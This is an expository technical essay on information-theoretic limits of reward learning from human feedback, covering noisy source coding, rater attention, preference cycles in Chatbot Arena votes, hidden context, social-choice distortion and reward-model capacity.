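Ordinary rate-distortion theory assumes that the encoder has access to the source, but a training procedure has access only to what the raters reported. Dobrushin and Tsybakov analysed this situation in 1962, and information theorists now call it remote or indirect source coding. The encoder compresses x, a noisy version of the true source s, but distortion is still measured between s and the reconstruction ŝ.

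The solution is to change the distortion measure. Kostina and Verdú (2014), in *Nonasymptotic noisy lossy source coding*, write the new one as

d̄(x, ŝ) = E[d(s, ŝ) | x],

which is the distortion of ŝ averaged over everything the true source might be, given the observation. With this measure, the problem becomes an ordinary one in which x is the source, at least for long blocks. *Shannon Bounds for Quadratic Rate-Distortion Problems* (2024) credits the general technique to Toby Berger. Witsenhausen (1980), in *Indirect rate distortion problems*, showed that it follows at once from a simple principle about conditional expectations, and that it also covers cases in which noise corrupts the decoder's output. The new measure has one important difference from the old: it may be above zero for every possible reconstruction, because even a perfect copy of x leaves some doubt about s.

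For yes-or-no questions the result is easy to derive. Suppose that each answer has a probability p of being wrong before the encoder sees it, and that compression then introduces errors at a rate q. The final answer is wrong if exactly one of these two errors occurs, so the overall error rate is D = p + q(1 − 2p). Compression with error rate q needs 1 − h(q) bits per question, as for the coin. Solving for q gives the formula in Kipnis, Rini and Goldsmith (2015), *Indirect Rate-Distortion Function of a Binary i.i.d Source*:

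R(D) = 1 − h((D − p)/(1 − 2p)), for D between p and one half.

With p = 16.4%, the estimate from InstructGPT, half a bit per question gives an error rate of about 24%, compared with 11% when the encoder sees the true answers. An error rate of 25% needs 0.45 bits per question instead of 0.19. At 1 bit per question, the encoder stores every label exactly, but the error rate is still 16.4%, and more bits cannot lower it.

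Squared error behaves similarly. The minimum error is the error of the best possible estimate of s from x plus the error from compressing that estimate. Only the compression error depends on the number of bits. This result, which Kostina and Verdú trace to Jack Wolf and Jacob Ziv, holds for a single draw as well as for long blocks, so it could apply to one body of values. Suppose people report the first of the four Gaussian aspects in the previous section, which had a variance of 4, with random noise of variance 1. The best estimate from one report has an error of 0.8. With two bits, the compression error is 0.2, for a total of 1.0, compared with 0.25 without noise. More bits would bring the total closer to 0.8 but never below it.

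Nobody can calculate this floor for a real reward model, because d̄ depends on how the observation relates to the source. Engineers can measure that relationship for a microphone or camera by recording something known. Measuring it for human judgement would require cases where the true reward is known independently of anyone's judgement.

### Several judges

The floor comes from having only one noisy observation of each answer. If three raters, each with an error rate of 16.4%, judge the same pair independently, their majority is wrong 7.2% of the time. The figure falls to 3.4% with five raters and 0.4% with eleven.

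Berger, Zhang and Viswanathan studied the general case in *The CEO problem* (1996). A chief executive wants to know something that she cannot observe. Her agents each observe it with independent errors and may not confer, and the total number of bits they can send her is limited. The question is how quickly her error falls as the number of agents and the total rate R increase. Vempaty and Varshney compare the known answers in *The Non-Regular CEO Problem* (2014). If the hidden quantity takes separate values, such as yes and no, the error falls exponentially with R. If it is Gaussian, the error falls only as 1/R. They find that if it is confined to a range, such as a probability between 0 and 1, the error falls as 1/R². In all three cases, the error approaches zero as the number of agents and R grow.

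If the reward model can generalise from one pair to another, a developer may learn more about what people value by labelling more pairs once each than by asking several people about the same pair. With an error rate of 16.4%, three labels on one pair carry 0.70 bits in total about its right answer, while one label on each of three unrelated pairs carries 1.07 bits in total.

All of this assumes that raters make errors independently. If every rater makes the same mistake on some pairs, for example because a fabricated reference looks genuine, the majority is wrong on those pairs however many raters there are.

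### Cao's floor and ceiling

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) applies the same kind of reasoning to human feedback in general. It models feedback in two stages. A person's values U produce an internal judgement H, which then produces the observable feedback Y, all in a known context S such as the prompt. Information can be lost at the first stage because people have limited time and ability to work out what their values imply, and at the second because a click or a rating cannot express the whole judgement. Each stage has a capacity, and by the data processing inequality the feedback carries no more information about the values than the smaller capacity, C.

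The floor on error comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result that says how often someone must guess wrong when they have too little information. Cao imagines a list of M possible value profiles, each equally likely and each with an action that suits it. The right action has a loss of at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, and any action that fits the wrong profile has a loss of at least ε + Δ. With information in bits, the expected loss is at least

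(ε + Δ) · [1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M].

Suppose there are 2²⁰ profiles, about a million, as 20 independent yes-or-no values would give. Identifying one takes 20 bits, so if the feedback supplies 10, 10 bits of uncertainty remain. By Fano's inequality, the remaining uncertainty is at most 1 bit plus 20 times the probability of guessing wrong, so that probability is at least 9/20, or 45%. If a wrong guess incurs the full loss of 1, the expected loss is at least 0.45. Reducing it to 0.10 would require at least 17 bits of capacity.

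The real error can be much higher than the 45% floor. If the feedback is a 10-bit message, it has 1,024 possible values, and a learner has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of identifying the right profile. The floor is close to the real error when the feedback instead conveys the entire profile half the time and nothing otherwise. Both kinds of feedback carry 10 bits on average.

The floor can also be very low, because it depends on how much loss a wrong guess causes. In one of Cao's examples, a profile is a ranking of several items, and the loss is the share of pairs that the learner puts in the wrong order. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible rankings, but two rankings may differ on only one of the 45 pairs, so Δ is 1/45. With a capacity C of 10 bits, the floor is about 1.1%. A shorter list of rankings that differ more from one another might give a higher floor, and Cao's "information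 wall" is the highest floor over all the lists one is willing to consider. Nobody has such a list for human values or has measured C.

The ceiling is a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee about how well a model will do on new data. It compares Q, a probability distribution over the model's parameters fixed before training, with P, the distribution after training on m samples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

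expected loss ≤ average loss on the training data + √[(D(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m].

The further a model has moved from Q, the more opportunity it has had to memorise its data, so the guarantee is weaker. Cao proves that the divergence D(P‖Q) is on average at most m·C plus other terms, including one for what the model learns about the data that is unrelated to the values. The same capacity C therefore appears in both the lower and upper bounds on the loss. Cao states that the two bounds apply to the same loss only if the training data come from the same artificial list of profiles and the training loss is an average over the values that the feedback leaves possible.

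In this form, the ceiling is useless for any capacity above 2.9 bits, because the loss can never exceed 1. The m in m·C cancels the m in the denominator, which leaves √(C/2), with C in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats). This term is 1.86 at 10 bits, and even at 0.36 bits it adds 0.35 to the training loss, no matter how much data there is. Measuring the divergence directly might give a much lower ceiling, but that ceiling would no longer depend on capacity.

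### Can more labels cross the floor?

The floor formula does not contain m, so more labels can never take the loss below the floor. They can still reduce a loss that is above it, so Cao's conclusion that "more samples alone cannot lower the risk" is, read strictly, too strong even within the model.

That claim is true in Cao's setting because each training sample involves a new set of values, drawn independently of the others. The learner chooses an action after receiving one piece of feedback about one set of values. More samples can therefore help the learner interpret feedback, but they carry no information about the values in the case it has to decide.

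Now suppose that n people share the same values and each gives fresh feedback, with independent errors at both stages. Together they can supply up to n·C bits, and the floor becomes

(ε + Δ) · [1 − (n·C + 1)/log₂ M].

In the worked case, two 10-bit judgements are enough to bring the floor on the error down to zero. At 0.36 bits per comparison, about 53 comparisons would do the same. A floor of zero means only that this argument no longer rules out zero error. The claim that more labels cannot cross the bound fails when the labels are independent judgements of the same values.

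The 45% floor does survive if the errors at the first stage are shared. Suppose a person forms one judgement, which keeps only 10 of the 20 bits in her values, and then answers a hundred questions about it. Her answers can gradually reveal the whole judgement, but not what it left out. The same is true of a group of people who all overlook the same things. More labels can still make up for random mistakes or for an interface that records little in each answer.

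Real labelling probably has errors of both kinds. InstructGPT's labels came from a team of about 40 contractors, whose random slips would tend to average out over many comparisons. But the contractors shared instructions, which during training put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluations, OpenAI asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". More labels under the training instructions would have reduced the random error but not corrected the mismatch in priorities.

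### Attention

Raters are most likely to share a blind spot where the important difference between two responses is hard to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by adding two quantities to the Bradley-Terry formula. The log odds that a rater picks response A over response B are

η + β·Δ,

where Δ is now the difference in reward that the rater would find after considering all the relevant information. The attention multiplier β, which cannot be negative, says how much of that difference affects the choice. The default η covers everything that pushes the choice one way regardless of the reward, such as the order of the responses or their formatting. Ordinary Bradley-Terry is the case where β is 1 and η is 0.

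The model draws on rational inattention, a theory from economics in which each unit of information takes effort to acquire, and people stop looking when more information is not worth the effort. In the simplest version, β is one divided by the effort per unit. Xing presents the formula as motivated by the theory, not derived from it, and the results below hold only as far as the formula does.

A comparison can be difficult because the responses are almost equally good ("hard because close") or because one is much better but few raters notice why ("hard because hidden"). The better response wins 52.5% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and raters pay full attention (β = 1), and also when the gap is 2 but β is only 0.05. A Bradley-Terry reward model therefore gives both pairs the same small difference in score. Xing argues that the hidden cases are the dangerous ones for AI alignment, because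 they include answers that are fluent but subtly misleading and plans whose risks appear only later. The 56% agreement on persuasiveness is ambiguous in the same way, because the arguments may have been about equally persuasive or the raters may not have read them carefully.

Low attention also reduces the information in each label. If β is zero and there is no default, the label is a fair coin flip. It has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum, and carries no information about the reward. For small β, the information is approximately

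½ · σ(η)[1 − σ(η)] · β² · Var(Δ),

in natural units, where σ(η) is the probability of choosing A when the gap has no influence. The important part is β². Halving attention cuts the information per label to about a quarter, so a developer needs about four times as many labels to make up for it.

Xing also derives a minimum number of labels for the simplest possible task. The gap is known to be either +δ or −δ, there is no default, and the learner has to say which response is better. To keep the probability of error at or below α in both cases, the number of labels n must satisfy

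n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / [βδ · tanh(βδ/2)].

For small βδ, this lower bound grows as 1/(βδ)². With α = 5%, it is 4 labels if βδ is 1 and 325 if βδ is 0.1. The best test in this situation, a majority vote, needs more labels than that. By direct calculation, it needs 11 if βδ is 1 and about 1,080 if βδ is 0.1.

| | Attention × gap = 1 | Attention × gap = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rater picks the better response | 73% | 52.5% |
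| Bits per label about which response is better | 0.16 | 0.0018 |
| Labels needed for 5% error, lower bound | 4 | 325 |
| Labels needed for 5% error, majority vote | 11 | about 1,080 |

A second theorem covers the choice between M possible reward functions. Like Cao, it uses Fano's inequality, but here every label is about the same unknown reward function, so the information adds up from label to label. Suppose there are 2²⁰ candidates, and a label distinguishes any two of them no better than it distinguishes +δ from −δ. An error rate of 5% then requires at least 27 labels when βδ is 1, and about 2,500 when it is 0.1. More labels reduce the lower bound on the error rate unless attention is zero. The theorem also applies when the learner chooses each question based on earlier answers, so choosing questions this way helps only if it leads to more informative labels.

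### What labels cannot identify

The sample bounds assume that the learner knows β and η. In practice it would have to infer them from the same labels as the reward, and Xing proves that this is impossible in general. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A to B, so the log odds are 0.41. This could reflect a reward gap of 0.41 with full attention, or a gap of 4.1 with an attention multiplier of 0.1. It could also be that B is better by 1 point, but A has a default advantage of 1.41 because it looks neater. All three explanations predict 60%, so more labels on this pair would not help to choose between them.

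In general, if each pair can have its own default, any rewards combined with any levels of attention can fit any set of comparison probabilities. If there are no defaults, the majority choice on each pair shows which response is better, but not by how much. Even then, if attention varies from pair to pair, there may be no set of scores that reproduces all the choice probabilities exactly.

This is not surprising, since each pair supplies one number and the model has three unknowns per pair. The result is strong because it rests on so few assumptions about attention and defaults, and a developer who can defend further assumptions may do better. For instance, if attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the labels identify the rewards up to a constant and a scale. Showing the responses in random order corrects for any advantage of being first, but not for a general preference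 for neat formatting. A larger reward model or more labels of the same kind would not remove the need for such assumptions.

Measurements other than choices might preserve more information about the strength of a preference. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap between the two bars' distances from the target is known for every choice. A choice carried 0.33 bits about the signed gap, which includes which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

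The same data show how much raters can differ. A given gap changed the log odds six times as much for the most sensitive participant as for the least, which by the square law means about 36 times as much information per choice when gaps are small. This difference might reflect eyesight or effort as well as attention, and β combines all of them. When participants looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, the log odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, almost the same increase as for one step in the true gap. However, people may also look longer at a bar because they are already inclined to choose it.

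Response times may be less informative when people compare long pieces of text than when they judge the angle of a bar, which takes a second or two and has a correct answer. A slow decision about text could mean that the rater finds the responses about equally good, that the rater is checking a reference, or that the text is long. Annotation platforms typically record how long each decision takes, and Xing suggests that they release those times so that researchers can test how informative they are.

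## What can a single score not represent?

A single score can reflect any number of values as long as they combine into one consistent ranking, but it cannot represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also does not record why one response ranks above another. When people disagree, a score learned from their pooled choices can hide how strongly each side feels. These losses would remain even with unlimited labels.

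### Many values on one scale

People often complain that preferences are, as Lambert puts it, "multidimensional, squashed into one number". If a response rates 7 for honesty and 3 for tact, nobody can recover those two ratings from an overall score of 5.

Economics has a standard reply. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of a single number, called utility. The axioms apply to outcomes and to gambles between them:

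- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still does so when the same chance of C is mixed into both.

The axioms put no limit on how many considerations go into a preference. Someone who would give up two units of tact for one unit of honesty can use the score 2 × honesty + tact. One response's score does not show this trade-off, but the reward function does, because an extra unit of honesty raises the score twice as much as one of tact. The function also takes the prompt as an input, so it can weigh honesty differently for a medical question and a birthday poem.

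The phrase "squashed into one number" conflates the score of one response with the function that scores all of them. A reward function that ranks 1,000 responses to a prompt picks one of 1,000! possible orders, which can take about 8,500 bits to specify.

A single score omits the reasons behind the ranking. Choosing among responses that the function already scores correctly doesn't require those reasons, but they matter for new kinds of response, where two reasons that used to produce the same scores, such as length and quality, can produce different ones.

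The theorem's conditions are also demanding, and Lambert thinks essentially none of them hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing and can be intransitive when the choice is complex. Someone who rejects every gamble with any chance of a forbidden outcome violates the continuity condition. A finite score can only approximate that refusal with a very large penalty.

Even if a person's preferences are perfectly consistent, comparisons may not show how strongly they prefer one response to another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility depends on which gambles a person would accept, while a Bradley-Terry score depends on how often raters choose one response over another. If 95% of raters prefer the response without a typo, but only 60% prefer the one without dangerous advice because the danger is hard to spot, the typo lowers the score more than the dangerous advice does.

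### Does a score carry only one bit?

*STRIDE* argues that scores carry too little information for teaching a model to reason. It starts from the bound mentioned earlier, that a reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit about what the model should have done, and often much less. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, the reward has an entropy of 0.08 bits per attempt, and if it never succeeds, the entropy is zero.

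The paper then extends the conclusion to scores in general, arguing that many different solutions must share a score because reasoning has many dimensions and a score has one. The difference in dimensions does not prove this, because written solutions are strings of characters, and every string can be given its own real number, for instance by turning its characters into decimal digits. The one-bit bound does not apply to real-valued scores either, because their entropy has no upper limit. Computers store scores with finite precision, but even a 16-bit score can carry up to 16 bits.

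*STRIDE* illustrates the problem with two wrong steps in solving 2x + 5 = 13. One step adds 5 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it, and the other jumps straight to x = 3. Both score 0.2. But 0.2 is not a binary reward, and a verifier could give one mistake 0.2 and the other 0.3.

A better argument is that the usual training algorithms use a score only to decide how strongly to encourage or discourage a response. They have no codebook that translates 0.3 into "you skipped a step", so they could not make use of extra digits. A language model can read a written comment without such a codebook.

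The paper's experiments fit this narrower argument. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, a model trained only on whether its final answers were right scored 74.6%, and extra computing power raised this to 75.2% at most. An earlier method that also gave each step a numerical score reached 81.4%, and *STRIDE*, with written comments, reached 84.6%. The method with numerical step scores thus achieved about two thirds of *STRIDE*'s improvement over the first model. *STRIDE* still trains the model on a reward of 0 or 1. It puts the comments in the prompt, where they help the model find solutions that earn the reward.

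### The cycle test

Circular preferences are a limit on scores of any precision. Xing gives an exact test for whether scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities: the log odds around every closed loop must add up to zero. For three responses, the Bradley-Terry formula makes the sum

(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0,

whatever the scores are. Conversely, if every loop adds up to zero, we can set one response's score to 0 and find any other score by adding log odds along a path between the two. All paths give the same answer.

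The three-response cycle in Dong and colleagues fails this test. Each two-thirds majority has log odds of 0.69, so the loop adds up to 2.08. This can happen even when every person's ranking is transitive. Suppose a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the utility theorem doesn't apply to the group even though it applies to each person.

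Choices can also fail the test when majority preferences don't form a cycle. If the log odds are 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C, scores can fit the choices only if about 88% of people prefer A to C. If only 75% do, no scores fit, even though majorities still prefer A to both B and C. Ten responses form 45 pairs but have only nine independent score differences, so an exact fit requires 36 separate coincidences unless people choose according to a common score.

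Xing's own example has three responses with true rewards of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Raters notice the difference between B and C much more readily than the other differences. With one choice of scale, the numbers are:

| Pair | True gap | Log odds | Share preferring the first | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
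| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

In each pair, the majority picks the better response. But if the developer compares all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so B, the second-best response, ranks first. More labels would not change this, because the calculation already uses the exact shares.

The reversal happens because, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted scores rank responses by their average share of wins. A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 64% because it beats C so often. The ranking also depends on how many comparisons the developer collects for each pair. A would come first if there were 1.5 times as many comparisons between A and B as for each of the other pairs.

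### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for this effect in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The data contained 57,477 comparisons among 64 models. Xing removed ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, and kept the largest group of models connected by the remaining comparisons. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

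The analysis splits the log odds into a part that scores can fit and a cyclic part that they cannot. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size. Some of this would appear by chance even if a single score per model explained everything, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across the simulations and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them.

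The best scores lost 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed win rates, or about 0.0013 bits after correcting for sampling noise. Xing also approximates the loss in nats as one eighth of the average squared cyclic part, which gives 0.0038 bits. Applying the same formula to the full log odds gives about 0.09 bits per vote, which is roughly how much better the full table of win rates predicts votes than a coin flip does. One score per model therefore keeps about 96% of the predictive information in the table.

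A small average loss does not guarantee a correct ranking. If we shrink the majorities in Xing's three-response example to 52%, 52% and 60%, the loss falls to 0.0032 bits per comparison, but B still comes first. But the cyclic share in that example is 31%, so reversals in the Chatbot Arena data are more likely to involve closely matched models.

The evidence for cycles is fairly fragile. It holds with a minimum of 50 or 200 votes per pair, but counting ties as half a win for each side weakens it to p = 0.06. Coding prompts had the largest excess, with a cyclic share of 8.1% against 4.5% expected by chance, but there were too few votes to rule out luck. Mathematics prompts had no excess.

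These votes are also pooled across many people and prompts. Pooling can create cycles, as it did for the three groups with different rankings, but it can also hide them. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on half of the prompts, and the reverse on the other half, all the pooled shares could be 50%. A reward model has to score responses to one prompt at a time, and we can't tell from the Chatbot Arena figure how common cycles are within a single prompt.

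A single score can also hide ordinary disagreement. Suppose that half of all voters choose A over B 90% of the time and the other half do so 10% of the time. The pooled share is 50%, so giving A and B equal scores fits it perfectly and the measured loss is zero. But knowing which half each voter belonged to would improve predictions by 0.53 bits per vote.

### Do richer embeddings make things worse?

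Cycles also bear on how detailed a reward model's embedding should be. In symbols, the two-part split of the shortfall that Dong and colleagues prove is

average of D(p̄‖p̃) + average of D(p̃‖q),

where p̄ is the true share of annotators who prefer one response, q is the share that the scores predict, and p̃ is the average of p̄ over all pairs that the embedding cannot tell apart. They call the first term embedding loss and the second agreement cost. An embedding that merges all responses has no agreement cost, because it predicts 50% for everything and equal scores reproduce that exactly. One that keeps every response distinct has no embedding loss, but it exposes all the cycles.

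They proved lower bounds on embedding loss and agreement cost, which move in opposite directions as the embedding becomes finer. They then measured both on three sets of human preferences: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (judgements of chatbot conversations). They embedded each item with a pretrained language model, varied the number of dimensions, and fitted one score to each group of items that the embedding merged. With more dimensions, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

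The decomposition by Dong and colleagues does not on its own support their conclusion that the largest representation can be worse than a smaller one. Their theorem assumes that each finer embedding preserves all the distinctions of the coarser one. The finer model can then copy the coarser model's scores exactly, by giving the same score to any responses that the coarser embedding merged. The lowest achievable total therefore cannot rise as the embedding gets finer. In their three-response example, it stays at 0.08 bits.

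An optimum in the middle must have another cause. The fitting procedure may not have found the best scores, the embeddings in the experiments may not have been nested in this way, or the theorem's limit on how far apart scores can be may have mattered. A smaller embedding might also generalise better from a limited number of labels, but the decomposition does not measure this because it treats the true shares as known. As the agreement cost shows, a better embedding does eventually stop helping, because the remaining loss comes from the disagreement itself.

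### Hidden context

Even when the pooled choices contain no cycles, they may not show which response is best for people on average. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this problem under the name hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context can include who the rater is, their mood and the instructions they received.

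Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Some students would benefit greatly from hearing about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, while the rest would find it a slight distraction. If 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 points each from the information, and the other 80% lose 1 each, including it gains an average of 1.2 points per user. But 80% of users prefer the answer without it, so a reward model trained on all users' comparisons gives that answer the higher score.

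Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule in which candidates earn points according to their place on each ballot. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, all pairs are compared equally often, and the model can give any response any score. The theorem explains the reversal in Xing's example.

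The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if disagreement about each response is independent of disagreement about the others and has the same distribution. Without that condition, any method that learns a score from preference comparisons will provably get the order of average utilities wrong for some population, even with unlimited data.

The Borda count usually gives extreme preferences less weight than average utility does. This hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that favoring the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous. Voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under a Borda count, so raters may have a reason to misreport theirs. Near-copies of a response can also affect the ranking, since every extra copy of C in Xing's example gives B another easy win. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment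 under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes work that counters the effect of copies by changing how much each comparison counts in the training loss.

Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic to test the effect of hidden context. Raters had chosen the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but a model trained on both halves is not given the criterion used for each comparison. The researchers measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. They also measured how well each model predicted the raters' judgements of helpfulness.

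| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both, ordinary score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row learns a probability distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. Responses that did well on one criterion and badly on the other tend to get a wide distribution. The researchers ranked responses by the bottom 1% point of the distribution, which penalises disagreement between the criteria. That point is still a single number per response, so much of the harm in the third row came from how training combined the two criteria rather than from having only one score.

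### Two meanings of distortion

Researchers who study voting also use the word "distortion", but for something different. In rate-distortion theory it is an error, and zero is perfect. In social choice theory it is a ratio:

highest achievable average utility ÷ average utility actually achieved.

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people get half of what they could have had. Researchers normally report the worst case over all possible populations. The definition doesn't involve bits, so a result about the distortion of RLHF in this sense is not a point on a rate-distortion curve.

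Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, apply the ratio to RLHF. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses with log odds of k times the difference, so a larger k means more decisive choices. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^−k)/(1 − e^−k),

however many people take part. For k = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method can guarantee only about 40% of the achievable average.

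The proof uses a small minority with strong preferences. With k = 5, suppose 2.5% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the others value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The minority almost always chooses A, and the majority chooses against it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of responses splits 50-50. There are no cycles, and equal scores fit the data perfectly. But A gives people about 2.5 times as much utility on average as any other response, and nothing in the pooled comparisons distinguishes it from the others.

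RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Without a KL budget, its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or 6.4 for k = 5. With a KL budget, the worst case grows exponentially with k. Fitted scores are most accurate for the pairs that people compare most often. If the policy has to stay close to a starting policy that mostly produces other responses, it must rely on scores that fit badly. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the exponential result still holds when the compared responses come from the starting policy itself.

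Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that uses no scores. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other policy within the same KL budget. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the minimum above, with or without a KL budget. Dropping the single score therefore improves the worst case, but the remaining factor of 2.5 comes from the comparisons. The guarantee covers only the average over all users, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that it does not extend to particular groups.

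These are worst cases, and the problem may be much milder in real populations. The bibliography of *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) includes a reply to Gölz and colleagues titled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner". Determining how severe the problem is in practice would require data on how strongly people feel about different responses, which pairwise choices do not provide.

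## Does the size of the reward model set the limit?

A finite reward model can represent only finitely many reward functions, so it cannot distinguish everything that people might value. But a typical reward model can store thousands of times more information than its labels contain, so a shortage of labels will probably limit it long before a shortage of parameters does. Whether it can also store all of human judgement depends on how much of that judgement the model learned before training on labels, and on how complicated human judgement is, which researchers dispute.

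### Counting reward functions

Reward models that fit in N bits can represent at most 2^N different reward functions. If people could hold more than 2^N different sets of values, at least two of those sets would have to share a reward function.

The number of states limits how many reward functions a model can distinguish, but it does not determine which ones. Suppose people's values consist of three yes-or-no answers, which allows eight combinations, and the model has only 2 bits, which allows four states. One designer might store the first two answers and merge combinations that differ only on the third. Another might use the same 2 bits to give three chosen combinations a state each and merge the other five. Even a one-bit model can represent any single reward function exactly, however intricate, if the designer builds that function into the program that reads the bit. The counting argument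 therefore cannot show that a small model must lose honesty or any other particular value.

### Smooth functions of many features

Most of the functions in such a count are noise that nobody would recognise as a set of values. If we assume, more reasonably, that similar responses deserve similar scores, covering numbers give the number of bits needed.

Storing a point takes few bits. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) uses the example of a single number between −1 and 1. Dividing that range into 100 intervals is enough to record the number to within 0.01. That takes 7 bits, and a list of d such numbers takes d times as many. A function of d numbers takes far more bits, because it can behave differently in every region of the space of possible inputs.

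Suppose a reward depends on d features of a response, each between 0 and 1, and that moving the features by some distance changes the reward by at most that distance. Dividing each feature's range into five equal parts makes 5^d cells. Within each cell, the reward can be zero at the edges and reach either 0.1 or −0.1 at the center without breaking this limit. Choosing the sign separately for each cell gives 2^(5^d) reward functions. Any two of them differ by 0.2 at the center of some cell, so no stored function can be within less than 0.1 of both everywhere. Keeping the error below 0.1 everywhere therefore requires a different stored function for each, which takes at least 5^d bits.

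| Features (d) | Bits needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 9.8 million |
| 13 | 1.2 billion |
| 14 | 6.1 billion |
| 20 | 95 trillion |

Mao and Xu (2026) give the general rule in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* For functions of d inputs with r bounded derivatives, the best worst-case error with m bits shrinks in proportion to m^(−r/d), even if the error is averaged over the inputs. Halving the error therefore takes 2^(d/r) times as many bits. With 14 features, that is about 16,000 times as many if the function has one bounded derivative, and twice as many if it has 14.

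No choice of network avoids this rule. Some deep networks appear to do better when researchers count parameters, but Mao and Xu show that the known constructions need more and more digits in each parameter, which cancels the advantage. Other functions are simpler. For a class built from weighted sums of simple network units, halving the error multiplies the bits needed by at most about 4, whatever the number of inputs. Mao and Xu conclude that the complexity of the functions being approximated sets the limit, and that the number of dimensions can be misleading.

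Human judgement is unlikely to be an arbitrary smooth function. If it were one of the 14-feature functions above, 300,000 labels would fall in at most 0.005% of the cells, and a reward model could do no better than chance in the rest. Real reward models predict judgements on new pairs well above chance, so either human judgement has much more structure than smoothness, or the models have knowledge that didn't come from the labels, or probably both.

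### Bits stored per parameter

The number of parameters is a poor measure of capacity unless one also knows how many bits each parameter holds. Mao and Xu describe a formula with three parameters that can approximate any continuous function on an interval as closely as one likes. It works because a real number can have unlimited digits. At 16 bits per parameter, the formula has 48 bits, so it can produce at most 2⁴⁸ functions.

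Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much of this space language models use. They trained small models on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so that every sequence contained 704 bits and there were no patterns to learn. They then calculated how many bits the trained model's predictions saved when encoding the data, and counted that saving as the amount memorised. It grew with the dataset until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

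Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because training may not find the parameters that would store the most. They also come from models with at most about 20 million parameters, so applying them to a larger reward model is extrapolation.

Other methods give different figures. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for very small models that memorised random labels, a task arguably closer to what a reward model does. The table uses each figure to calculate the capacity of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and compares that capacity with the information in 300,000 binary labels. The labels carry at most 300,000 bits, or about 108,000 at the rate estimated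 for InstructGPT's raters.

| Basis | Bits per parameter | Capacity of the model | Multiple of 300,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the file at 16-bit precision | 16 | 9.6 billion bits | 32,000 |
| Random text | 3.6 | 2.2 billion bits | 7,200 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 1.2 billion bits | 4,000 |
| Random labels | 0.78 | 0.47 billion bits | 1,600 |
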